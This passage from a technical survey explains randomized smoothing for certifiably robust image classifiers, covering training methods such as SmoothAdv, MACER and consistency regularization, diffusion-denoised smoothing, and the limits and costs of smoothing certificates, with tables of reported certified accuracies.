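**SmoothAdv**, the method of Salman and colleagues, attacks the smoothed classifier during training. For each training image it searches within a chosen distance for the picture $x'$ that maximises

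$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[F_y(x'+\varepsilon)\big],$$

and it then trains the network on noisy copies of that picture. The logarithm has to be outside the average. Suppose two noisy copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The logarithm of the average gives a loss of 0.79, whereas the average of the logarithms gives 2.36, nearly all of it from the one bad copy. An attack on the average of the logarithms puts its effort into single copies that are already lost, and Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective. Salman and colleagues also found that ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier without noise, led to noticeably smaller certified accuracy.

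**MACER** puts the certified radius itself into the loss. Vote counts do not respond to tiny changes in the weights, so they provide no gradient for training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, replace each vote by the softmax probabilities, whose averages over noisy copies are $\bar F_c(x)$ for class $c$, and minimise

$$-\log \bar F_y(x) + \frac{\lambda\sigma}{2}\max\{\gamma - \xi(x),\,0\}, \quad \xi(x) = \Phi^{-1}\big(\bar F_y(x)\big) - \Phi^{-1}\Big(\max_{c\ne y}\bar F_c(x)\Big).$$

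The second term applies only to images that the averaged network classifies correctly. Since $\sigma\xi/2$ is the two-sided radius, the term rewards larger radii until $\xi$ reaches $\gamma$. Zhai and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 8, which corresponds to a radius of $4\sigma$. Without this limit, the gradients would explode, because $\Phi^{-1}$ becomes extremely steep near 1.

**Consistency training** penalises disagreement between a classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the same image. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) adds a cross-entropy term to the ordinary noisy loss, comparing the probabilities for each copy with their average. If the classifier gives "cat" 90% on one copy and 50% on another, this term is 0.73, compared with 0.61 if it gives 70% on both. The method needs only two copies per image and no adversarial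 attacks during training.

Jeong and Shin object that methods such as SmoothAdv and MACER use a network's confidence as a measure of its stability under noise. If the network gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40% on every noisy copy, all the copies vote for "cat", but the radius computed from the average probability of 0.6 is only $0.25\sigma$. Training on that average pushes the network towards high confidence, which the certificate does not require. MACER reduces the mismatch by multiplying the logits by 16 in the radius term, which turns a 60–40 split into 99.8 to 0.2. In an MNIST example, consistency training produced lower but steadier confidence than the other methods.

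### Certified accuracy and training time

Zhai and colleagues compared the first three methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-110 for each. The average certified radius in the last column counts misclassified images as having a radius of zero.

| σ | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 75% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.416 |
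| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 74% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.538 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 81% | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.556 |
| 0.50 | Gaussian | 65% | 41% | 23% | 9% | 0% | 0.491 |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 50% | 44% | 38% | 29% | 0% | 0.709 |
| 0.50 | MACER | 66% | 53% | 38% | 19% | 0% | 0.726 |
| 1.00 | Gaussian | 47% | 34% | 21% | 14% | 5% | 0.458 |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 45% | 38% | 32% | 25% | 19% | 0.787 |
| 1.00 | MACER | 45% | 38% | 32% | 25% | 18% | 0.792 |

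At $\sigma=0.5$, SmoothAdv has 15 points lower ordinary accuracy than Gaussian augmentation but more than three times its certified accuracy at radius 1.5. MACER keeps the ordinary accuracy of Gaussian augmentation but improves certified accuracy less than SmoothAdv at large radii. The pattern is the same on ImageNet at that noise level, where MACER leads SmoothAdv by 64% to 54% at radius 0 and trails it by 31% to 37% at radius 1.5.

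The comparison is somewhat unfair to SmoothAdv at small radii. Salman and colleagues released hundreds of models, and Zhai and colleagues chose the one with the largest average radius at each noise level, which favours models that do well at large radii. Salman and colleagues chose the best model for each radius and reported 73% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, against 71% for the best MACER model. Pre-training on other images and using extra unlabelled ones raised SmoothAdv's figure to 81%, a larger gain than any difference between SmoothAdv and MACER at that radius.

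The methods differ more clearly in training time. At $\sigma=0.25$ on CIFAR-10, Gaussian augmentation took 1.3 hours, MACER 61.6 and SmoothAdv 82.9. Jeong and Shin report that one of their CIFAR-10 models was more robust than those from the other methods they tested and trained 2.7 times faster. Adding their term to the strongest existing training method raised the average radius only from 0.785 to 0.799, so the term is more useful as a fast replacement for slower methods than as an addition to them.

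More recent work has looked for other penalties that add little computation. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, proved a bound in which both the error on new data and the certified radius depend partly on the spectral norm of each layer's weights, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. To lower this norm, they penalize weight vectors in the same layer that point in similar directions.

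### Choosing the noise level

The radius is $\sigma$ multiplied by $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, so doubling the noise doubles the radius only if $p_A$ stays the same. If $p_A$ is 0.99 at $\sigma=0.25$, the radius is 0.58. Increasing $\sigma$ to 0.5 then gives a larger radius only if $p_A$ remains above 0.88.

For a linear classifier, the two effects cancel exactly. At the point $(3,1)$, the toy rule from the first section gives the predicted class 94.5% of the vote at $\sigma=1$ and 78.8% at $\sigma=2$, and the formula gives the true radius of 1.6 both times. Estimating the vote from samples makes the certified radius depend on $\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.25$, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of only 0.80.

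For deep networks, more noise extends the reach of the certificates but costs accuracy close to the image. On ImageNet with Gaussian augmentation, Cohen and colleagues measured these certified accuracies:

| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

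The best noise level at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 is half the radius. The same is true at these radii for Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10, so half the expected attack size is a reasonable starting point when that size is known. The average certified radius is a poor basis for choosing the noise level. For SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10, it is highest at $\sigma=1$, where the classifier misclassifies more than half of the unperturbed images.

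An operator also cannot simply pick the best $\sigma$ for each picture. The proof compares two noise distributions with the same $\sigma$, one centered on the original picture and one on the attacked picture. If $\sigma$ depended on the picture, the attack could change it, and the theorem would no longer apply.

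## Removing the noise with a diffusion model before classifying

Gaussian augmentation, SmoothAdv and MACER train the classifier itself to cope with noise. This takes a lot of compute for a large network and is impossible for a customer who can only send pictures to someone else's classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it, a second network that removes most of the noise.

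### Why the certificate survives a denoiser

If $f$ is the classifier and $D$ the denoiser, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big[f(D(x+\varepsilon))=c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier, since the two together take a noisy image and return a class. The radius formula and sampling procedure stay the same. The certificate covers the combined system's vote, not the original classifier used alone.

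A poor denoiser makes the radii small or the certified labels wrong, but the certificates remain valid. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, whose distribution the developer knows exactly, because the theorem covers the attack. Salman and colleagues point out that earlier defences tried to remove adversarial perturbations from images and soon failed against stronger attacks. DISTRO, a detector with its own certificates, builds on this method.

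Salman and colleagues trained their denoisers with two objectives. The first is the mean squared error between the denoised picture and the original, $\|D(x+\varepsilon)-x\|_2^2$. The second, the stability objective, is the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities for the denoised picture and its label for the original. The stability objective doesn't penalize pixel errors that don't affect the label, and it gave better certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. It needs gradients from the classifier, so when they had no access to the classifier's internals, they trained the denoiser with other networks in place of the classifier.

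An ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet had a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5. Adding a denoiser raised this to 33%, or to 31% when the denoiser was trained with substitute classifiers instead of the ResNet-50 itself. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 52%, so the denoisers of 2020 closed much of the gap but not all. Each noise level also needed its own denoiser.

### Estimating the clean picture in one step

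In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model, a method they call diffusion denoised smoothing.

The training of a diffusion model mixes each clean picture $x$ with standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, in proportions that depend on a timestep $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

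This is the forward process. As $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and $x_t$ goes from an almost clean picture to almost pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. Putting its prediction $\hat\epsilon$ into the formula and solving for $x$ gives an estimate of the clean picture:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

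Randomised smoothing adds noise without shrinking the picture, so its noisy copies $x+\sigma\epsilon$ don't have the form that the network learned from. Multiplying a copy by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ gives $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\sigma\epsilon$. This matches the forward process when $\sqrt{\alpha}\,\sigma = \sqrt{1-\alpha}$, or equivalently

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} = \sigma^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

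The whole procedure for one noisy copy is short:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.
2. Find the timestep whose $\alpha_t$ satisfies the equation above.
3. Multiply the noisy picture by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$.
4. Run the diffusion model once and compute $\hat{x}$.
5. Classify $\hat{x}$ with the ordinary classifier and record the vote.

Repeating this with fresh noise gives the counts that Cohen and colleagues' procedures need for a prediction or a certificate.

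With $\sigma=0.5$, the equation gives $\alpha = 1/1.25 = 0.8$ and $\sqrt{\alpha}=0.894$. Suppose a pixel value is 0.6 and the noise adds 0.3, which is 0.6 standard deviations. Multiplying the noisy value of 0.9 by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ gives 0.805. If the network predicts noise of 0.5 standard deviations instead of 0.6, the estimate is $(0.805 - 0.447 \times 0.5)/0.894 = 0.65$. The remaining error of 0.05 is $\sigma$ times the 0.1 error in the predicted noise.

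Diffusion models usually work on pixel values between −1 and 1, whereas published radii assume values between 0 and 1. The example is correct when $\sigma$ is measured on the −1-to-1 scale. Noise of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 1.0 after conversion to that scale, so the right setting is $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\sqrt{\alpha}=0.707$. A developer who picks the wrong timestep gets worse pictures but valid certificates, since the theorem depends only on the noise that step 1 adds. It is more serious to forget to convert the radius, because a radius computed on the −1-to-1 scale is twice as large as it should be for 0-to-1 pixels. A developer who reports it unchanged claims protection that nobody has proved.

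On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a BEiT-large classifier, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters. Certified accuracy was 71.1% at radius 0.5, where the best specially trained networks had reached 57%. At radius 3.0 it was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

Part of the improvement over the 2020 denoisers comes from training on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and measured an unchanged classifier's accuracy on the denoised images. At $\sigma=0.5$, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. A single diffusion model can therefore handle every noise level and still do better than a denoiser made for just one.

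### Why one step can beat many

Diffusion models normally generate pictures in hundreds of steps. Each step estimates the clean picture, mixes the estimate with the current noisy picture, and adds a little fresh noise. The results are sharper than a one-step estimate, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers label them correctly less often. With heavy noise, one step produced a blurry picture that was mostly faithful to the original, while many steps produced a realistic picture that sometimes showed something else.

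Two later papers help to explain this. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, showed that an ideal multi-step process draws at random from the clean pictures that could lie behind the noisy one. The probability of each candidate is proportional to

$$p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_a\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of clean pictures and $x_a$ the noisy picture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, proved that the one-step estimate is close to the average of those candidates if the model predicts the noise well.

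Suppose the only candidates are a cat and a dog, and both are equally common. At $\sigma=0.5$, if the cat's squared distance from the noisy picture is 0.5 less than the dog's, the cat is $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the dog, so its probability is 73%. The multi-step process then returns the dog in 27% of runs, while the one-step estimate is always the same blend of 73% cat and 27% dog. If the classifier labels that blend "cat", this noisy copy always adds a vote for "cat" with the one-step estimate, compared with 73% of the time with the multi-step process.

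If randomness is the problem, a multi-step process without fresh noise should do better. Carlini and colleagues tried a deterministic sampler with 18 steps, which runs the diffusion model 35 times per picture. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=1.0$, it raised the accuracy of a Wide ResNet on denoised pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, and that of a vision transformer from 50.8% to 54.0%. The Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, gained much more, perhaps because blur reduces its accuracy more. These are not certified accuracies, and 35 runs per noisy copy would make certification far slower.

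### Spending more computation on each noisy copy

DensePure keeps the random multi-step process. For each noisy copy, it runs ten reverse steps 40 times with different random numbers, classifies the 40 resulting images and passes on the majority class as one vote. The inner randomness doesn't invalidate the certificate, because the Lipschitz bound from the previous section holds for the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, including the probability that a random process outputs "cat".

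In the example above, a single run would return the cat 73% of the time, and a majority of 40 runs would return it more than 99% of the time. But if single runs on a noisy copy return the right class only 40% of the time, a majority of 40 runs returns it only about 7% of the time. DensePure therefore helps when most noisy copies already favour the correct class. Xiao and colleagues found that using more reverse steps raised certified accuracy with the inner vote and lowered it without the vote.

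On ImageNet at radius 1.0, DensePure reports 67.0% certified accuracy, compared with 59.8% for its rerun of Carlini and colleagues' one-step method with the same classifier. The size of the gain is uncertain because the reruns differ from the published results. The ImageNet rerun was better than the 54.3% that Carlini and colleagues had reported. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the rerun was worse than the published result, so DensePure's 64.6% is 8.4 points above the rerun but only 1.6 points above the published 63.0%. DensePure also needs a lot of computation, with 400 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy.

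DiffSmooth uses its extra computation on the classifier, which takes much less compute to run than the diffusion model. It denoises each noisy copy once, makes up to 21 new noisy versions of the result, and averages the classifier's probabilities over them. The classifier must be trained on noisy pictures. The new noise is part of the base classifier, so the certified radius still depends only on the $\sigma$ of the first noise.

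A classifier trained on noisy pictures does badly on the smooth ones that a diffusion model produces. Adding some noise back makes them more like its training data. Without the diffusion model, extra noise only adds to the noise already there. When Zhang and colleagues tried that on ImageNet, ordinary accuracy fell from 56.8% to 32.0%.

Their ImageNet results also show how much certified accuracy depends on the classifier. In the table, "noise-trained" means trained with Gaussian augmentation, and every figure is a certified accuracy.

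| Classifier | Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Noise-trained, no denoiser | 66.4% | 48.6% | 37.0% | 18.4% | 10.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard, one-step diffusion | 67.4% | 49.0% | 33.0% | 17.4% | 8.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Noise-trained, DiffSmooth | 66.2% | 57.8% | 44.2% | 28.6% | 19.8% |
| BEiT-large | Noise-trained, no denoiser | 82.0% | 70.2% | 51.8% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
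| BEiT-large | Standard, one-step diffusion | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| BEiT-large | Noise-trained, DiffSmooth | 83.8% | 77.2% | 63.2% | 37.6% | 24.8% |

When both use the same classifier, one-step diffusion does about as well as Gaussian augmentation at small radii and somewhat worse at large ones. Most of the improvement Carlini and colleagues reported over earlier methods therefore seems to come from their stronger classifier. The diffusion model allows that classifier to be used without retraining.

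DiffSmooth does better than both, even with fewer runs of the diffusion model. With 2,000 noisy copies and five classifications of each, it reached 60.0% at radius 1.0 on BEiT-large. The one-step method reached 54.3% with 10,000 copies, which required five times as many runs.

### Errors in the predicted noise

A pre-trained classifier learned from clean pictures, and denoised pictures are not quite clean. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace the difference to errors in the predicted noise. Substituting the forward process into the one-step formula gives

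$$\hat{x} = x + \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon) = x + \sigma\,(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon).$$

The denoised picture is the original plus $\sigma$ times the prediction error, as in the pixel example. The prediction error shrinks as $\sigma$ rises, because noise is easier to predict when it makes up most of the input. But the error shrinks more slowly than $\sigma$ grows, so the denoised picture ends up further from the original. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, this distance grew with $\sigma$, both in pixel values and on a measure of visual similarity. Denoising therefore causes a covariate shift in the pictures that reach the classifier.

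The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on denoised training pictures, as Carlini and colleagues did in some experiments. Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that random noise rarely produces the worst errors, so they search for them. For each training picture, they draw noise $\epsilon_0$ and change it to increase the classifier's loss on the denoised picture:

$$\epsilon_1 = \epsilon_0 + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\epsilon}\,[-\log f_y(\hat{x}(\epsilon))]\big).$$

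Here $f_y$ is the probability of the correct class, and $\eta$ is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. The classifier is then trained on the picture produced by denoising with $\epsilon_1$. Unlike SmoothAdv, which changes the picture and keeps the noise random, this method changes only the noise. One step moves each noise value by at most a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, so the altered noise is still about as strong as ordinary noise. Certification uses ordinary random noise, as the theorem requires.

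These are their certified accuracies at radius 1.0:

| Classifier behind the diffusion model | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, unchanged | 54% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuned on denoised pictures | 59% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned on adversarially chosen noise | 64% | 46.6% |

The ImageNet figures come from 100 images. The standard error of the 64% is $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.36/100} = 4.8$ percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 55% to 73%. If the two fine-tuned versions ran on different images, the standard error of the gap between them would be 6.9 points, which is larger than the gap.

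Testing both versions on the same 100 images would make the comparison more precise, because only the images on which they differ would count. The adversarial version certified five more images. Even if it gained five and lost none, all five would favor the same version by chance once in 16 tries. The 10-point gain over the unchanged classifier is more convincing, because ten gains and no losses would be an equally one-sided result that occurs by chance about once in 500 tries. Any losses would weaken that evidence.

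The CIFAR-10 figures come from 500 images and have standard errors of about 2 points. Fine-tuning clearly helps there, while the further gain of 3.8 points from adversarial noise is plausible but less certain. Adversarial noise also did not help in every setting. Plain fine-tuning did better on ImageNet at $\sigma=1.0$ and radius 0.5, with 62% against 60%, and had higher ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$, with 79.0% against 76.4%.

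Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their results as a new state of the art, but they leave DensePure and DiffSmooth out of their tables. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, DensePure's 67.0% is higher than their 64%, and DiffSmooth's 63.2% is about the same. The classifiers and test images differ too much to rank the three methods.

Their average certified radii appear to leave out misclassified images, so they need a correction before they can be compared with those in the previous section. The reported average for ImageNet at $\sigma=0.5$ is 1.367. With 10,000 noisy copies, no radius can exceed 1.60, and only 79% of images were classified correctly, so the average could be at most 1.26 if misclassified images counted as zero. Multiplying the reported averages by accuracy puts them on the same basis as MACER's. On CIFAR-10, this gives 0.84 at $\sigma=0.5$, above MACER's 0.726, but 0.50 at $\sigma=0.25$,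 below MACER's 0.556.

### Why Carlini and colleagues' own figures differ

For the unchanged classifier, Carlini and colleagues reported 54.3% on ImageNet at radius 1.0, almost the same as the 54% that Hedayatnia and colleagues measured for their method. The agreement is partly luck, because the original experiment used BEiT-large on 1,000 images, while the later one used a BEiT-v2 classifier with less than a third as many parameters on 100 images. At radius 0.5, the original figure is 71.1% and the later one is 62%. The 71.1% came from $\sigma=0.25$, a noise level that the later ImageNet experiment did not include. At $\sigma=0.5$, the original figure is 67.8%, and the remaining gap is within sampling error.

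On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, the original figure is 32.1% and the later paper's is 23.0%. The main difference is the classifier. Carlini and colleagues used a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, while Hedayatnia and colleagues used a ResNet-110, the usual choice in earlier work on smoothing. When Carlini and colleagues switched to a Wide ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, their figure fell to 26.1%. They explain that the transformer is less affected by the shift that denoising introduces.

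The fine-tuned figures are harder to reconcile. Carlini and colleagues reached 35.5% with the transformer and 36.4% with the Wide ResNet, both on the full test set. Hedayatnia and colleagues report 42.8% for the same kind of fine-tuning on the older ResNet-110. The ResNet-110 is a weaker classifier, so it cannot explain the better result, and the 6.4-point gap over the Wide ResNet is nearly three standard errors for a sample of 500. The two groups probably fine-tuned differently. Comparisons within one paper are therefore the fairest, because the results are more likely to share the same training method and test images.

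### Diffusion purification has no certificate

Diffusion purification also adds noise to a picture, removes it with a diffusion model and classifies the result, but the purpose is to remove the adversarial perturbation. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. Xiao and colleagues note that it has no provable guarantee. It classifies a purified picture without counting votes over many noisy copies, so it gives no lower bound on $p_A$ and therefore no certified radius. The only evidence for its robustness is that particular attacks failed.

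Xiao and colleagues do offer a theory of when purification should work. They consider an ideal purifier that always returns the most probable clean picture. Suppose a common cat photograph and an unusual dog photograph lie a distance $d$ apart, and the cat photograph has the higher density by a factor $r$. On the straight line between them, the purifier returns the cat up to a distance of

$$\frac{d}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2 \ln r}{d}$$

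from the cat photograph. With $d=4$, $r=1{,}000$ and $\sigma=0.5$, that is 2.43, which leaves 1.57 on the dog's side. At $\sigma=1$, the cat's share grows to 3.73, and a change of only 0.27 turns the dog into a cat. More noise thus protects common pictures at the expense of rare ones. Nobody can compute these distances for real photographs, because the true density is unknown, so the theory explains a tendency and certifies nothing.

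Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, tested diffusion denoising on tasks other than naming the main object. They used DINOv2, a vision transformer whose features suit many tasks, and applied one-step denoising to each picture. They call the method diffusion denoised smoothing, but they measured robustness with attacks and reported no certified radii. These results are for the largest DINOv2 model they tested, on pictures that nobody had attacked:

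| Task and measure | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 97.5% | 98.0% | 83.5% |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | 76.9% | 77.0% | 63.2% |
| Retrieval of matching buildings, average precision | 88.9% | 88.6% | 66.5% |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Denoising at a high noise level raised the depth estimation error by 57%. Estimating depth depends on detail across the whole picture, whereas an image can still be classified correctly after losing most of its detail. In one segmentation example, denoising removed a boat, and the predicted map was empty.

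Low noise did almost no harm but gave little protection against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 3/255. Classification accuracy was 46.3% under one standard attack, but only 2.2% under an attack that also varies the picture's position and size. Attacks that included the diffusion model in their calculations weakened the defence further.

The high-noise defence withstood every attack that Belousov and colleagues tried. Their limit allowed attacks with an ℓ2 length of up to about 4.6 on a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. At $\sigma=1$, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only 3.81, so it could not have proved the protection they observed. Their attack on this defence also used only one random draw of noise at each of its 50 steps. An attacker who averaged over many draws would get a more reliable direction and might succeed.

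## Checking what a smoothing certificate costs and leaves uncovered

Smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius, while many attack tests, including those of Belousov and colleagues, limit how much each pixel value can change. Readers have to convert the radius to compare the two.

### From a radius to a limit per pixel value

If no value in an image with $d$ pixel values changes by more than $\epsilon$, the image changes by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ in ℓ2 distance. A certified ℓ2 radius of $r$ therefore also certifies an ℓ∞ radius of $r/\sqrt{d}$.

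For CIFAR-10, $d=3{,}072$ and $\sqrt d \approx 55.4$, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to about 2.3/255 in every pixel value. For ImageNet, $d=150{,}528$ and $\sqrt d\approx 388$, so a radius of 1.0 covers changes of only up to about 0.66/255 in every value. Pixel values in most stored images are multiples of 1/255. Changing every value in an ImageNet image by one such step produces a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 1.52, which a radius of 1.0 does not cover, though it does cover one-step changes to any 65,000 of the values.

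### Why more noise does not solve the problem

Certifying an ImageNet picture against the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that radius requires noise with $\sigma \ge 3.2$, which would obscure almost all of the picture because pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

In 2020, three groups studied whether non-Gaussian noise could certify larger ℓ∞ radii. Blum and colleagues proved that noise that can certify an ℓ∞ radius $\epsilon$ for every base classifier must have a mean square of order $d\epsilon^2$ in 99% of the pixel values. Kumar and colleagues found that, with noise drawn independently from one distribution for each pixel value, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, the same rate as in the Gaussian conversion. Yang and colleagues (not the group behind ImageNet-OOD) reached a similar limit for all methods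 that use only the class probabilities under noise.

A classifier based on the sum of all pixel values shows where $\sqrt d$ comes from. If an attacker raises every pixel value by $\epsilon$, the sum rises by $d\epsilon$, while independent noise gives it a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt d$. The shift is therefore $\epsilon\sqrt d/\sigma$ standard deviations, so a change too small to detect in any one pixel is easy to detect in the sum unless $\sigma$ grows with $\sqrt d$. The certificate has to account for this classifier because it must hold for every base classifier.

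Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, argue that a denoiser eases these limits by reconstructing what the noise destroyed. The denoiser does help a network handle a given amount of noise, but it is part of the base classifier, so a given radius still requires the same amount of noise. The limits do not apply to methods that use the network's weights.

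### Failure probability and abstentions

A smoothing certificate's failure probability per picture, $\alpha$, can be made much smaller with a modest increase in noisy copies, although Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) warn in *LipNeXt* that this takes many more. If 10,000 copies agree at $\sigma=0.5$, tightening $\alpha$ from 0.001 to one in a million lowers the certified radius from 1.60 to 1.50, and doubling the number of copies restores it. However, no number of copies brings $\alpha$ to zero, and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson consider even $\alpha=0.001$ unacceptable wherever a guarantee must be absolute.

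The failures add up when one picture needs many certificates. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and a full-size street scene from the Cityscapes dataset has about 2.1 million pixels. At $\alpha=0.001$ per pixel, about 2,100 labels in one picture could have false certificates. The simplest way to keep the chance of any false certificate in the picture below 0.001 is to divide $\alpha$ by the number of pixels, which leaves about $5\times10^{-10}$ for each.

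Laousy and colleagues use a slightly less strict correction and leave a pixel unlabelled unless its leading class demonstrably has more than 75% of the vote. With a diffusion denoiser, their system left 24% of Cityscapes pixels unlabelled at $\sigma=0.25$ and 53% at $\sigma=1.0$. Accuracy over all pixels was 77% and 47% respectively, so nearly every labelled pixel was correct.

Certified accuracy counts only images that are both certified and correctly classified, so abstentions count as errors. Some papers also report a certified ratio, which counts every certified image whether or not its label is correct. In one ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing had a certified ratio of 70.1% at radius 0.14 but a certified accuracy of only 56.1%, because 14% of the images were certified with wrong labels.

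### Radii that rounding makes false

The smoothing theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and a picture consists of ten white pixels, each with the value 1. Adding noise with $\sigma=1$ to a white pixel always gives a multiple of 0.001, because the machine drops any finer digits. Adding noise to a black pixel, whose value is 0, returns the noise itself, which has finer digits, as in 0.0417, about 7% of the time.

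Suppose a classifier answers "cat" if all ten noisy values are multiples of 0.001, and "dog" otherwise. It answers "cat" for every noisy copy of the white picture, so 100,000 copies certify a radius of 3.81. The certificate is false, because turning all ten pixels black is a change of length 3.16, which is within that radius, and "dog" then gets 53% of the vote.

Voráček and Hein showed in 2022 that ordinary floating-point numbers allow the same failure. In one of their examples, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26, but a change of length 0.8 altered the answer. Standard code therefore does not deliver a guarantee for every possible network, though the result does not imply that ordinary networks have false certificates, because Voráček and Hein designed their classifiers to exploit rounding. Drawing the noise from the same fixed grid for all pictures makes the addition exact and barely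 slows the computation.

### What the average certified radius rewards

The average certified radius, which Zhai and colleagues used to compare MACER with SmoothAdv, can rise without any improvement on hard images. $\Phi^{-1}$ is steep near 1, so raising the correct class's share of the vote from 99% to 99.9% on an easy image adds $0.76\sigma$ to its radius, while raising it from 60% to 65% on a hard image adds only $0.13\sigma$.

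The earlier example of a network that calls every CIFAR-10 picture a frog is an extreme case of this. With 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, a tenth of the pictures get a radius of $3.81\sigma$ and the rest count as zero. At $\sigma=2.1$ the average radius is 0.80, higher than MACER's best of 0.792. Sun, Mao, Müller and Vechev made this argument in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, and reached a leading average radius on CIFAR-10 with training strategies that included discarding hard pictures.

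Certified accuracy at several radii is harder to inflate, as long as all the figures come from one model at one noise level. Many tables instead report the result from the best noise level for each radius, and no single smoothed classifier can match that whole set of results.

### The price of 10,000 forward passes

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that certifying one CIFAR-10 picture with a diffusion denoiser and 10,000 noisy copies took 14.07 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card. At that speed, certifying the 10,000 test pictures would take one card 39 hours, and a service that certifies a million pictures a day would need 163 cards.

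Smoothing without a denoiser is faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet picture on server hardware, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. With 10,000 copies, the times would be about 1 and 12 seconds. Hu and colleagues note that the computation required has limited most evaluations to 1,000 pictures or fewer. With 1,000 pictures, an accuracy estimate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

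### A guarantee on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a threshold on the network's score for a single noisy copy. They first run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration pictures. Wrong approvals can only come from pictures that this certificate rejects, so they choose the lowest threshold that noisy copies of the rejected pictures rarely pass. In use, they take 50 noisy copies to determine the label and one more to decide whether to approve it, so each picture needs 51 passes instead of 2,000.

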